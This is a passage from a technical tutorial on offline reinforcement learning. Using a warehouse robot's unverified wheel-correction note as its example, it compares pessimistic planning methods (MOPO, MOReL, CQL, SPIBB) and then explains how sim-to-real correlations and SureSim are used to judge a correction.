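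The penalty guarantees that a policy's value under the penalized rewards is never higher than its true value, so the planner maximizes a lower bound. To derive this, Yu and colleagues first bound the effect of a wrong prediction at a single step. The resulting error in the policy's value is at most c times the distance between the predicted and the true outcome, where c limits how strongly the value depends on the outcome. They then add up these errors over a whole run and set λ = γc. They also prove that the resulting policy falls short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the total uncertainty over that other policy's run. The models learned from past behaviour, so uncertainty is low there, and the new policy should do about as well as that behaviour or better.

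All this holds only if u is at least as large as the model's actual error for every situation and action. Yu and colleagues assume this in their proof, but in practice they use an estimate, which they say has no theoretical guarantee.

The wheel note example shows how easily the condition fails. The corrected model predicts a stopping distance of 1.2 m, and the safe limit is 1.5 m, so a fast crossing is dangerous only if the model underestimates the distance by more than 0.3 m. The predictions of the models built without the note differ by 0.29 m. If the engineer uses that figure as u, the model's error exceeds u whenever a fast crossing is dangerous, and the guarantee does not hold in any of those cases.

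### Ending simulated runs in unknown regions

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard line instead of charging a gradual penalty:

1. Train several world models on the records (four in the experiments).
2. For each situation and action, find the largest difference between any two models' predictions.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, mark the action as unknown in that situation.
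4. Change the model so that an unknown action leads to an added state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.
5. Plan in the changed model with any ordinary method.

The five models trained without the note differ by up to 0.8 m in their predictions for a fast stop. A limit of 0.5 m on this disagreement rules out the fast crossing, while a limit of 1 m permits it without penalty. After training on the note, the models differ by only 0.1 m, so both limits permit the crossing.

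Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the changed model can exceed its true value by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², if simulated runs start in the same situations as real ones. R is the largest possible reward, and α is the model's largest error among the actions marked as known. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 198, which is nearly the full range of possible values, from −100 to 100. Long plans weaken this guarantee as they weaken the simulation lemma. The proof also requires α to be a guaranteed limit on the model's error, but disagreement between models only estimates that error.

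Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a hard cutoff. It ends simulated runs when they enter unknown regions and gives them zero reward from then on, without the negative reward −κ. That deters an agent only if its ordinary rewards are positive. A robot that loses a point for every second of delay would score better by ending its run early, so its designer needs the negative reward.

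### Lower values for unseen actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without a world model. Their method, CQL, trains a value function Q(s, a) towards the usual target, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next action, but adds a second term for the training to minimize:

α × (average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions).

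This lowers the values of actions that the new policy prefers and raises the values of actions in the records. If Q can take any value, one round of training gives

Q(s, a) = target − α(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes the action and π_β(a|s) is the probability that past behaviour took it. The ratio is the same one that importance sampling uses. Suppose the new policy always takes a certain action. If past behaviour took it half of the time, its value drops by α. At 10% the value drops by 9α and at 1% by 99α.

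Kumar and colleagues prove that a policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error in the records. The proof assumes for simplicity that every action appears at least occasionally in the records, which isn't true of fast crossings.

CQL also has no obvious place for a developer to enter the technician's note. It would learn from the recorded slow crossings and keep the robot slow whether or not the note is true.

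### Keeping the old policy where data are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, fall back on the old policy itself. Their method, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Count how often the records contain each action in each situation.
2. If the count is below a threshold N, give the action exactly the probability that the old policy gave it.
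3. Give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

Suppose the old policy crosses the aisle slowly 70% of the time, takes a detour 25% of the time and waits 5% of the time. The records contain 140 slow crossings, 50 detours and 10 waits, and N is 20. SPIBB leaves the probability of waiting at 5% and gives the other 95% to either the slow crossing or the detour, whichever has done better.

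With probability 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

(4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)),

minus the improvement that the data predict. S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and V the highest possible return. One of the experiments used a grid of 25 cells with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a highest return of 1. For N = 10 and 95% confidence, the formula allows a loss of about 180, so it gives no protection at the thresholds people actually use.

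The experiments are better evidence. Laroche and colleagues repeated them 100,000 times with new random datasets and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary offline learning often produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because some actions were recorded only once or twice and the learner overestimated them after a lucky outcome. SPIBB did better than the old policy except with a low threshold and the smallest datasets. A variant that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action, but never raise it, lacks SPIBB's guarantee but outperformed it in most of the experiments.

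### Early benchmark results

The MOPO, MOReL and CQL papers all used D4RL, a collection of records from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert performance. Across 12 walking and running datasets, Kidambi and colleagues reported average scores of 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO.

Scores varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. CQL was strongest on mixtures of good and bad behaviour. On records that combined an expert with random actions, it scored 91 with the two-legged walker, while no competitor scored above 3. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random actions grew, because it stays close to whatever the records contain. MOPO did badly on some datasets with narrow or expert behaviour. On one that included a trained expert's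 runs, it scored 24, while plain imitation scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) still describes this as a common weakness of MOPO.

Two other experiments by Yu and colleagues come closer to testing a correction that permits something new. In the first, they took records of a simulated animal running and changed the reward to include jumping. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, while the same method without the penalty averaged −981, with wildly varying results. In the second experiment, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle to its recorded direction. MOPO beat the best recorded run at 30 degrees, scored less than half as much as that run at 60 degrees, and had a negative score at 90 degrees. So a penalty can let an agent go a moderate distance beyond its records. In both experiments, however,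 only the goal had changed, and the physics the models had learned was still correct.

### The penalty in the warehouse

The corrected model predicts that a fast crossing saves 10 seconds. An engineer who uses MOPO's formula with u = 0.29 m must choose λ in seconds per metre. In the table, a slow crossing counts as 0 and its uncertainty is treated as negligible.

| λ | Penalty | Score of a fast crossing | Robot's choice | Chance p that gives the same score |
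|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 seconds | 10 | fast | 0% |
| 20 | 5.8 seconds | 4.2 | fast | 9.7% |
| 34.5 | 10 seconds | 0 | either | 16.7% |
| 40 | 11.6 seconds | −1.6 | slow | 19.3% |

The last column comes from the earlier calculation, in which the time lost to a wrong note is 60p seconds per crossing, so choosing λ means choosing p. An engineer who sets λ to 20 is treating the note as about 90% reliable, perhaps without noticing. For a single decision like this one, the penalty adds nothing to a direct estimate of p. It is useful when a planner compares thousands of actions and nobody can estimate a probability for each.

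The choice of u matters just as much. With λ at 40, disagreement among the models trained without the note gives a score of −1.6. MOPO's original measure, the spread each model predicts, is 0.1 m and gives a score of 6. Disagreement among models trained with the note is only 0.04 m and gives a score of 8.4. The robot would cross fast in the last two cases.

The theoretical formula, λ = γc, doesn't give a usable value of λ here. The constant c would have to be a number of seconds per metre, but no finite number works because the expected loss in the aisle jumps from 0 to 60 seconds when the stopping distance passes 1.5 m.

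The remaining option is to choose λ by trial and error. For most datasets, Yu and colleagues tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 and reported whichever gave the better final performance in the test environment. The range of settings that work can also be narrow. Laroche and colleagues tested another method that penalizes rarely recorded actions. It performed very well with a coefficient of 0.003, but at 0.002 or less its policies were as reckless as those learned without a penalty, and at 0.004 or more they ignored the goal. Tuning λ this way would again require fast crossings in the real warehouse.

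### The case against explicit conservatism

Two lines of research question whether these penalties work for the stated reason, and whether agents need them at all.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned world model with the true one. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty based on model uncertainty became zero. On five of nine datasets, the agent's score fell from between 88 and 115 to between 6 and 17, although one would expect a perfect model to improve it. Scores barely changed on two of the three datasets for one of the robots.

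The problem comes from the short simulated runs. Suppose each run starts from a recorded situation and lasts five steps. Some situations can then be reached only at the fifth step. Training uses their estimated values to update the step before, but never updates those estimates, because no run continues from there. The policy learns to favor the situations whose estimates are too high, and the error spreads. In a simple test environment, such situations made up 0.4% of those visited. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for them, the problem disappeared.

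The remedy, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next step. It worked with the true model, and with a learned model it did about as well as the best penalty methods. RAVL is still pessimistic, but about values instead of the world model.

This weakens the benchmark evidence for MOPO and similar methods. Sims and colleagues found that the old penalties tend to be high where these untrained values occur, so the penalties may have helped by accident. They also point out that world models for these benchmarks are already highly accurate, and that model error is a separate problem that may need its own penalty. A false correction is a model error, so high D4RL scores are weak evidence of how well a penalty would protect the robot from one.

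*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) drops the penalty altogether. In its example, an agent chooses between two levers, but the records cover only the first, which gives a reward half of the time. An agent with a large enough λ always pulls the first lever, however good the second one is. The paper's agent tries the second lever briefly and then keeps to the better one, so it loses a little if the second lever is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

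Their full method, NEUBAY, trains 100 world models and treats each as a possible description of the real environment. Each simulated run uses one model throughout. The policy has access to the history of the run, so it can infer which model fits. Training maximizes the policy's average return over all the models. Runs are long, often 64 to 512 steps, and stop when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records. Long runs reduce the problem that Sims and colleagues found because they give less weight to the estimated value at the end of the run. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256.

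| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL, mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the lower average on all four benchmarks, but it had the best mean result on 7 of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour and 5 of the 7 with mediocre behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage.

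Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY. On the D4RL walking tasks, a small penalty barely changed the average score (80.4 instead of 80.1), and a large one lowered it to 57.4. On one dataset, though, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best penalty size (λ) differed between datasets, and Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's other settings in the test environment too.

Their argument applies to the warehouse more directly than the scores do. The expected loss of 1.5 seconds per fast crossing assumes that the robot never learns. Suppose instead that it has 1,000 crossings ahead, crosses fast until its first collision, and crosses slowly from then on. If the note is right, it saves 10,000 seconds. If the note is wrong, the first collision comes after 50 crossings on average, for a net loss of 2,500 seconds. With p at 19.2%, the expected gain is 0.808 × 10,000 − 0.192 × 2,500,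 or about 7,600 seconds. By this calculation the robot should try the fast crossing, even though a single fast crossing, taken alone, isn't worth the risk.

The best argument for pessimism is that a failed experiment can do serious harm. Trying a bad lever wastes one pull, but the robot's plan carries a 19.2% chance that a collision is almost certain. That risk may be acceptable if a collision can never do more than waste 3,000 seconds of work, but not if a person might be in the aisle. The robot could learn the stopping distance far more safely by braking in an empty aisle. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing back penalties where safety is critical, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

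The benchmarks can't show whether an agent should plan pessimistically with an untested correction. Their datasets come from the environments in which the researchers later tested the policies, so none contains a false statement about how the environment has changed. Pessimism is the better default when the first mistake could be serious or irreversible. When mistakes do little harm and the agent can notice them, a pessimistic penalty mostly delays learning.

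### When past behaviour is the wrong anchor

So far, caution has meant staying slow, which is how the robot behaved before. Now suppose the technician leaves the opposite note, saying that the new wheels slip and the robot needs 1.8 m to stop even from its usual 1 m/s. If this is true, the usual crossing is dangerous, and a method that stays close to past behaviour will keep repeating it.

CQL raises the value of the usual crossing because it appears so often in the logs. SPIBB has thousands of records in which this crossing went well, but all of them are from the old wheels. If the engineer discards those records, as the coverage check requires, no action has enough data and SPIBB copies the old policy everywhere. The SPIBB variant described in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) takes probability away from rarely recorded actions that look bad, but it can only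 move that probability to actions with enough records. There are none here, so the variant can't help either.

A world model can at least take the warning into account, but the penalty for disagreement between models then counts against slowing down. Crossing the 20 m aisle takes 20 seconds at the usual 1 m/s and 40 seconds at 0.5 m/s. The corrected model predicts an expected loss of 60 seconds from collisions at the usual speed and a delay of 20 seconds at half speed. Suppose the predictions of models trained on the old logs match for the usual crossing but differ by 0.2 m for the slower one, which the logs don't contain. With λ at 40, the penalized loss at half speed is 20 + 8 = 28 seconds, so the planner chooses it. With λ at 250, a more cautious setting, that loss is 70 seconds, so the planner returns to the usual, more dangerous speed. MOReL does the same if it marks half speed as unknown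 and κ is large.

The remedy is to choose the fallback action deliberately instead of taking it from the logs:

1. List the actions that are available whether or not the correction is true. Include slower versions, detours, stopping and handing over to a person.
2. Estimate the loss from each action if the correction is true and if it is false.
3. Remove any action that could lead to an unacceptable outcome, such as an injury.
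4. From the rest, choose the action with the lowest expected loss. If nobody can defend a probability, choose the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

For the warning about slipping wheels, the losses per crossing might be as follows.

| Action | Warning is false | Warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at the usual 1 m/s | 0 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Cross at 0.5 m/s | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
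| Take a detour | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |

Half speed has the smallest worst-case loss, and also the lowest expected loss if the warning has more than a one-in-three chance of being true. If a collision could injure someone, step 3 rules out the usual speed even if that chance is lower. Nobody has tested half speed on the new wheels, but it leaves a wide margin. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to about a quarter, so the robot could still stop within 1.5 m if it needed as much as 6 m from its usual speed.

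The engineer can then use this fallback in SPIBB instead of the old policy. Laroche and colleagues tried something similar, using records from a random policy and a better policy as the fallback. Their proof no longer applied, but SPIBB still beat its competitors. However, it wasn't fully safe with low thresholds and very small datasets.

For the original note, which permits fast crossings, the same procedure leads back to the slow crossing. It does so because the robot has stopped gently on the new wheels many times since the change, not just because it has always crossed slowly.

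### True corrections that are never used

A conservative planner also rejects corrections that are true. The reviewer estimates an 80.8% chance that the robot could safely cross fast. If it could, keeping it slow wastes 10 seconds per crossing, or almost three hours over 1,000 crossings, and this loss would not appear in accident reports. Like a false restriction, rejecting the correction also keeps the robot from collecting evidence that could overturn the decision, so p stays at 19.2%.

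Extreme caution can keep an agent from doing its task. Laroche and colleagues tested a method that plans for the worst environment consistent with the records. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, and never went to the goal.

Stating how much time a refusal loses makes it easier to decide when to gather evidence. If a brake test takes the robot out of service for ten minutes, 60 fast crossings would make up the lost time, provided the note is true. The reviewer should therefore record a refusal together with what would lift it, for example "no fast crossings until someone has measured stops from 2 m/s on this floor with a full load".

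## Testing a correction in a simulator and judging how far the result carries over

A brake test takes the robot out of service for ten minutes, and a collision in the aisle loses 3,000 seconds of work. In a simulator, the robot can make 10,000 fast crossings overnight without damaging anything, so an engineer will often want to try the note there first. The result's usefulness depends on how closely the simulator resembles the warehouse. Roboticists call the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality the sim-to-real gap.

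### Circular tests

To simulate a crossing, the engineer has to specify the robot's stopping distance on the new wheels. The obvious choice is the 1.2 m given in the note. With that figure in both the robot's world model and the simulator, the robot crosses fast, always stops within the safe limit of 1.5 m, and finishes all 10,000 crossings without a collision.

The result would be the same if the real stopping distance were 1.8 m, because the real distance does not enter the test anywhere. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after a new observation, makes this precise. The robot is certain to pass whether the note is right or wrong, so

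P(note wrong | robot passes) = p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p.

The chance that the note is wrong was 19.2% before the test and is still 19.2% after it. More simulated crossings don't change it.

The test shows whether the robot uses the note and whether the planner wrongly applies it to the second robot, which still has its old wheels. But ruling out such misuse would not be enough to bring p below one in six.

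Circularity can be hard to notice when the robot and the simulator read the stopping distance from the same configuration file, or when software fills in the simulator's physics. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated scene from a single video. It sets each object's mass and friction by asking a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images. The values may be good guesses, but a guessed friction value can't support a correction about friction. The reviewer should ask, for every quantity the correction changes, where the simulator's value came from and whether anyone measured it.

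### Varying the disputed quantity

A better test keeps the note in the robot's world model and changes the simulator. The robot then plans for a stopping distance of 1.2 m but stops in a different distance on the simulated floor, as it would in the warehouse if the note were wrong.

Suppose the supplier measured 1.2 m at 2 m/s, and tyre grip limits the braking. If f is the friction in the aisle as a share of the friction on the supplier's track, and v is the speed in m/s, the stopping distance in metres is

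d = 1.2 × (v/2)² / f.

| Friction compared with the test track | Stop from 1.8 m/s | Stop from 2.0 m/s | Stop from 2.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 m | 1.20 m | 1.45 m |
| 90% | 1.08 m | 1.33 m | 1.61 m |
| 80% | 1.22 m | 1.50 m | 1.82 m |
| 70% | 1.39 m | 1.71 m | 2.07 m |
| 60% | 1.62 m | 2.00 m | 2.42 m |

At 1.8 m/s, the robot reaches the 1.5 m limit when friction is about 35% lower than on the track, compared with 20% lower at 2 m/s. The slower speed adds 1.1 seconds to the 20 m crossing, so the robot would still save 8.9 of the 10 seconds. An engineer who simulated only the value in the note would have had no reason to look for this compromise. One formula is enough here, but a simulator can make the same comparison when load, wheel slip and sensor delay interact.

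The table shows which floors are dangerous but not which floor the warehouse has. An engineer can easily forget this when the simulator draws the friction at random. If the draws are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, the robot overshoots the limit from 2 m/s in half of the runs. If they are spread evenly between 75% and 100%, it does so in a fifth. Neither share is an estimate of p, because both depend on the range the engineer chose.

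Engineers can also use random variation to train a policy, a method known as domain randomisation. The simulator draws new values for friction, mass and other uncertain properties in each run, and the policy must learn behaviour that works for all of them. OpenAI's robot hand made the method well known. In 2018, the company trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block in the fingers of a human-like hand. On the real hand, the policy completed a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with zero for one trained without random variation. In 2019, OpenAI widened the ranges of the random values automatically as training progressed, and the hand learned to solve a Rubik's cube, though not reliably.

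Domain randomisation helps only with the properties someone chose to vary, and mainly within the ranges they set. Wide ranges also reduce performance. The robot could drive at no more than 1.2 m/s if it had to stop within 1.5 m on a floor with 30% of the test track's friction, and it would lose almost two thirds of the time saving.

### How closely simulated results match real ones

Much of the recent evidence on the sim-to-real gap comes from robot arms that handle household objects. Researchers run the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot and compare the scores. Their usual measure is Pearson's correlation. If policy i scores Rᵢ in reality and Sᵢ in simulation, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, it is

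r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²).

A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Many papers also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all policies, so 0 means a perfect ranking.

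In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues turned short videos of six real scenes into simulated copies in which a physics engine calculates motion. They ran each of five policies 20 times in each real scene, for 600 real runs in all, and compared the results with over 93,000 simulated runs. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.83.

To achieve this, they first had to train each policy briefly on data that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without that step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Their tests suggested that the policies had trouble mainly with small visual differences, such as lighting, and less with wrong physics. They also ran the same policies in LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark that does not copy real scenes. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95% there, although their real performance ranged from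 poor to good.

Ranawaka and colleagues did not adapt the policies to the simulator, and they report a mean correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks and a rank violation of 0.018. When they tested PolaRiS in the same way, its correlation was more than 0.59 lower, which puts it at about 0.32 at most. The gap between 0.83 and 0.32 suggests that a published correlation depends on the test procedure as well as on the simulator.

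A video world model has no built-in physics engine. It generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's actions, and a vision-language model usually judges from the finished video whether the task succeeded. *WorldGym* tests policies in this way, starting from a single real image. Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the study, gives these success rates for three policies on 17 tasks, with ten real trials per task:

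| Policy | Real robot | World model |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The averages differ by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and 170 real trials per policy are too few to establish much closer agreement. But the correlation for individual tasks was 0.78, so the simulated scores account for about 61% (0.78²) of the variation in the real ones. The model can be right on average and still be far off on a particular task. The ranking is also less certain than it seems, because 170 trials are too few to distinguish a real success rate of 18.5% from one of 20%.

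In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) obtained the highest correlation, 0.989, when they compared 4,186 generated videos of eight policies with RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) obtained correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 on four tasks in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. Their simulator's results were slightly too optimistic on three of the tasks. They took all 20 starting positions per task from the range on which they had trained the simulator, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

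| Simulator | Type | Policies compared | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | Physics engine | 5 | 0.83, average of six scenes |
| SimFoundry | Physics engine | 3 or 5, depending on the task | 0.91, average of seven tasks |
| WorldGym | Video model | 3 | 0.78, across individual tasks |
| RoboWorld | Video model | 8 | 0.99, on overall scores |
| Interactive World Simulator | Video model | 4 types at several stages of training | 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the task |

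Correlations tend to be higher for overall scores than for single tasks, because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. These figures therefore can't be used to rank the simulators. PolaRiS's correlation averaged 0.83 within its scenes but was 0.98 when Jain and colleagues compared its overall scores with RoboArena. The correlations for single tasks are more useful to a reviewer who wants to know about one manoeuvre in one aisle.

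Even those correlations can change with the model's design. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, raised the correlation by up to 0.45 by changing how a video model compresses images while keeping the training budget the same.

### Ranking policies and predicting failures

Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of incorrect physics by varying friction and mass by up to 20% and the robot's control settings by up to 10%. The correlation stayed at 0.76 or higher, but the scores of all the policies fell. That correlation could be enough for an engineer who wants to pick the best of five policies. The drop in scores matters more to the reviewer of the wheel note, who has to know how often the robot will fail.

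Most developers of these simulators don't promise accurate failure rates. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) states that it mainly aims to reproduce relative performance, not a policy's exact behaviour. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same goal and reports an average correlation of 0.942 on three tasks.

Correlation suits that goal because it ignores scale. Halving every simulated score, or adding 20 points to each, leaves r unchanged. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, and also gives the fitted line:

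simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points.

On this line, a policy that always fails in reality succeeds in 10.5% of simulated runs, and one that never fails in reality succeeds in only 92.5%. Adding recorded failures to the model's training data lowered the first figure from 18.4% to 10.5%, a substantial improvement for studying failures, but raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95.

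An experiment on an earlier version of WorldGym is more worrying for someone testing a correction. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used the LIBERO simulator in place of reality and added random disturbances to a policy's actions, so that the policy did things unlike those in the world model's training data.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success predicted by the world model |
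|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, average of four task groups | 67% | 42% |
| Weak disturbance | 9% | 50% |
| Medium disturbance | 6% | 28% |
| Strong disturbance | 0% | 12% |

The world model ranked the three disturbed policies correctly, with a correlation of 0.96 between their true and predicted scores. Yet it predicted a 50% success rate for a policy that succeeded 9% of the time. It also underestimated the undisturbed policy, whose actions resembled the training data, and rated it below the weakly disturbed one. The predictions for the disturbed policies have standard errors of 15 or 16 points, so this reversal could be chance. The direction of the errors is still a concern, because a correction that permits something new makes the robot do unfamiliar things, and a simulator with this bias would favour the corrected policy over the old one. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting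 with the World through Video* (2026), similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new situations.

The correlation also depends on how widely the real success rates of the policies in a study vary. Suppose a simulator's scores differ from the real ones by random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected correlation is 25/√(25² + 5²), or 0.98. If they have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it is 3/√(3² + 5²), or 0.51. The reviewer usually wants to compare the same robot with and without the correction, and these two versions may be much more alike than the policies in a published study.

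When a study includes only a few policies, a high correlation can also arise by chance. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation would still exceed 0.9 about one time in seven with three policies, and about one time in 50 with five. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies, with five real runs per policy on each task. Both world models it tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality.

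With video models, the judge adds its own errors. When Quevedo and colleagues showed their judge videos of a real robot, it recognised 81% of the successes and rarely mistook a failure for a success. Such a judge tends to overstate failure rates even if the generated video is perfect. RoboWorld's judge instead scores progress from 0 to 5, and Jeon and colleagues instructed it to give partial credit for progress made before the video itself went wrong. This makes the comparison between policies fairer, but the score is no longer a success rate.

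### Policies trained entirely in simulation

Another way to examine the gap is to train a policy in simulation and count how often it succeeds on a real robot. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (June 2026) trained a video model that others had adapted for robot control, using about 800 simulated demonstrations per task, extensive domain randomisation and no real demonstrations. On a real arm, the policy had an average success rate of 35% across lifting objects, opening drawers, and picking up and placing objects.

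That is a useful result for a robot that has never practised in reality, but a policy that fails in 65% of trials is not ready for unsupervised work. The failure rate doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap by itself, since the policy may sometimes fail in simulation too. Policies trained in simulation can also do much better. Ranawaka and colleagues trained one from scratch on simulated data, and it put a pot on a stove in 99% of real trials. Their simulator closely copied the scene in which they tested the robot.

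Another of their experiments shows how training in a simulator can affect the simulator's value as a test. They further trained a general-purpose policy on simulated demonstrations of 13 tasks.

| | Simulated success | Real success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training, 13 tasks | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| After the training, 13 tasks | 61% | 46% | 15 points |
| Before the training, 7 other tasks | 37% | 26% | 11 points |
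| After the training, 7 other tasks | 33% | 26% | 7 points |

The training improved real performance on the 13 tasks by 18 points, compared with 31 in the simulator. The policy may have partly learned features of the simulator that don't exist in reality, much as a planner exploits errors in its world model. Real success did not change on the seven tasks left out of training. An engineer who trains the corrected robot in a simulator should therefore expect it to look better in that simulator than it is in reality, and should test it in a different one if possible.

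### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that paired simulated and real measurements have to show whether a simulator is useful, and that a realistic appearance is not enough. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim that uses such pairs to correct the simulated success rate:

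1. Draw many situations at random from those the robot will face.
2. Run the policy in a simulated copy of each one.
3. Choose a few of the situations at random and run the real robot in them too.
4. Average the differences between the real and simulated results in these pairs, and add that average to the simulated success rate.

In the simplest version, with N simulated runs and n further cases that have both a real and a simulated result, the estimate is

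(average of the N simulated results) + (average of real minus simulated in the n pairs).

Suppose a robot arm that packs parcels succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 20 cases run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 17 times in simulation (85%) and 13 times in reality (65%). The simulated rate is 20 points too high in these cases, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 0.90 + (0.65 − 0.85) = 0.70.

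The estimate is higher than the real success rate of 65% because the arm succeeded in 85% of the simulated versions of the 20 cases, compared with 90% of the 1,000 other simulated runs. This suggests that the real tests happened to use somewhat harder cases, and the method adjusts for that.

Twenty pairs leave a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate, which a confidence interval expresses as a range. The procedure for a 90% interval produces a range that contains the true rate at least 90% of the time. The interval's width depends mainly on how consistently the simulator errs. If the simulator were too optimistic by the same amount in every case, a single pair would be enough to correct it. The table gives approximate 90% intervals for two ways the same totals of 13 and 17 successes could arise.

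| Evidence | Pairs with different results | Estimate | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 real runs alone | – | 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.83 |
| With simulation, if every real success was also a simulated success | 4 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| With simulation, if real and simulated results are unrelated | 8 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.47 to 0.93 |

Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. The real results have a variance of 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.23. When real and simulated results agree well, the differences have a variance of 0.16, which narrows the interval. When they are unrelated, the variance of the differences is 0.36, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator.

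The intervals in the table rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for 20 pairs. SureSim uses a stricter method that is valid for any number of runs, as long as every score lies between known limits. The simple version computes one interval for the simulated average and another for the average difference, then adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together. A 90% interval allows a 10% chance of error, and this version assigns about nine percentage points of that to the few pairs and one to the many simulated runs. The version Badithela and colleagues prefer combines all the results into one calculation, which gives narrower intervals.

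They tested the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to pick up a tomato and place it on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. Real and simulated results for the same object correlated at 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the average width of the 90% interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. This saved over 25% of the real trials they would otherwise have needed for an equally narrow interval.

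For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When this policy was restricted to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. More simulation doesn't overcome this limit. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated runs, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

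A saving of a fifth to a quarter is modest for thousands of simulated runs, but the interval accounts for the simulator's errors, which a correlation from someone else's study cannot do. The guarantee requires that the real and simulated situations come from the same distribution. The experiment only approximately met this condition because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. The guarantee no longer holds if an engineer runs the paired tests only on easy cases but the simulations on all cases.

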